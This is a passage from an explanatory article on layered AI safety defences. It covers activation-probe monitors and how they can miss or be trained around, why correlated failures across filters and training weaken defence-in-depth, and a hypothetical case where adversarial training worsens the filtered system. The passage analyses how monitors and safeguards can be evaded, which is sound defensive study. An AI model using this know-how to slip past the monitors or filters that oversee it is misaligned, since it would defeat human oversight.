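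These monitors can fail. A probe learns from examples, so it can miss a kind of bad behaviour that the examples don't include, just as safety training can miss an unknown trigger. It may also detect something that merely accompanies bad behaviour in the training data, such as a topic or writing style. Anthropic's interpretability team said in December 2026 that its tools for reading internal activity were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

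Developers also have to decide whether to train against the monitor. If they penalise the model whenever the probe raises an alarm, the alarms may stop because the behaviour has gone or because the model's activations have changed so that the probe no longer detects it. Developers can't use the probe to distinguish the two cases. A monitor that isn't used for training or choosing checkpoints remains useful as a test, for the same reason that held-out prompts do.

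### When layers multiply protection

Since each of these defences can fail, developers combine them. Bengio and colleagues describe layers of defence, from training through screening to monitoring after release, and compare them to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this strategy, defence-in-depth, as multiple layers of "independent safeguards", and independence is important because layers that share a weakness can all fail against the same attack.

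Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1 = 0.1\%$$

If all three miss the same attacks, the share is 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing. Most real systems probably fall somewhere in between. Imagine that 5% of attacks are of a difficult kind that each layer misses 90% of the time. To miss 10% overall, each layer must miss about 5.8% of the others. Even if the layers' failures are otherwise unrelated, the share that gets through is

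$$0.05\times0.9^3 + 0.95\times0.058^3 \approx 3.7\%$$

That is 37 times the figure for unrelated failures, although each layer still looks exactly as good as before when tested alone. An attacker who finds the difficult kind and uses only that gets through 73% of the time.

Layers of defence are likely to share failures if they rely on the same information. If a safety-trained language model and a filter built from a copy of it are trained on the same collection of jailbreaks, they may well fail on the same attacks. A spending cap doesn't read the prompt, so an attack that confuses the model has no effect on the cap. This is a good reason to prefer a layer that works differently over a third classifier with a slightly better score.

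Developers can measure how often layers fail on the same attacks by running every test attack through every layer, even if an earlier layer has already blocked it, and counting the joint failures. If two layers each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks and their failures are unrelated, both will miss about 10 of the same attacks. If they both miss 40, the second layer stops only 60 of the 100 attacks that the first one misses, instead of about 90. The test should include adaptive attacks, because a fixed collection may contain few difficult ones.

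Extra layers can block more harmless requests even if they don't improve protection. For example, three layers that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests block up to 3% together.

### Testing training and screening together

Adversarial training can make a model more robust when tested alone but make the whole system less safe. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator sends 1,000 attacks to a language model before and after adversarial training, then repeats the test with a filter that blocks 900 of them.

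| | Successful attacks, model alone | Successful attacks, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 400 | 40 |
| After adversarial training | 240 | 60 |

Training halved the number of attacks that succeed against the model among the 900 that the filter catches, from 360 to 180. Among the 100 that the filter misses, successes rose from 40 to 60. The developer sees a large improvement in the model, but 50% more attacks now succeed against the system that people use.

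Something similar could happen if the filter and the training both relied on natural-language attacks. Both might then miss odd strings of tokens, which succeeded more often against Qwen3-4B after its extra safety training. The developer therefore has to compare the trained model with an untreated one both with and without the filter. If the trained model does worse behind the filter, the developer can train it again on the attacks that the filter misses, along with the earlier ones.
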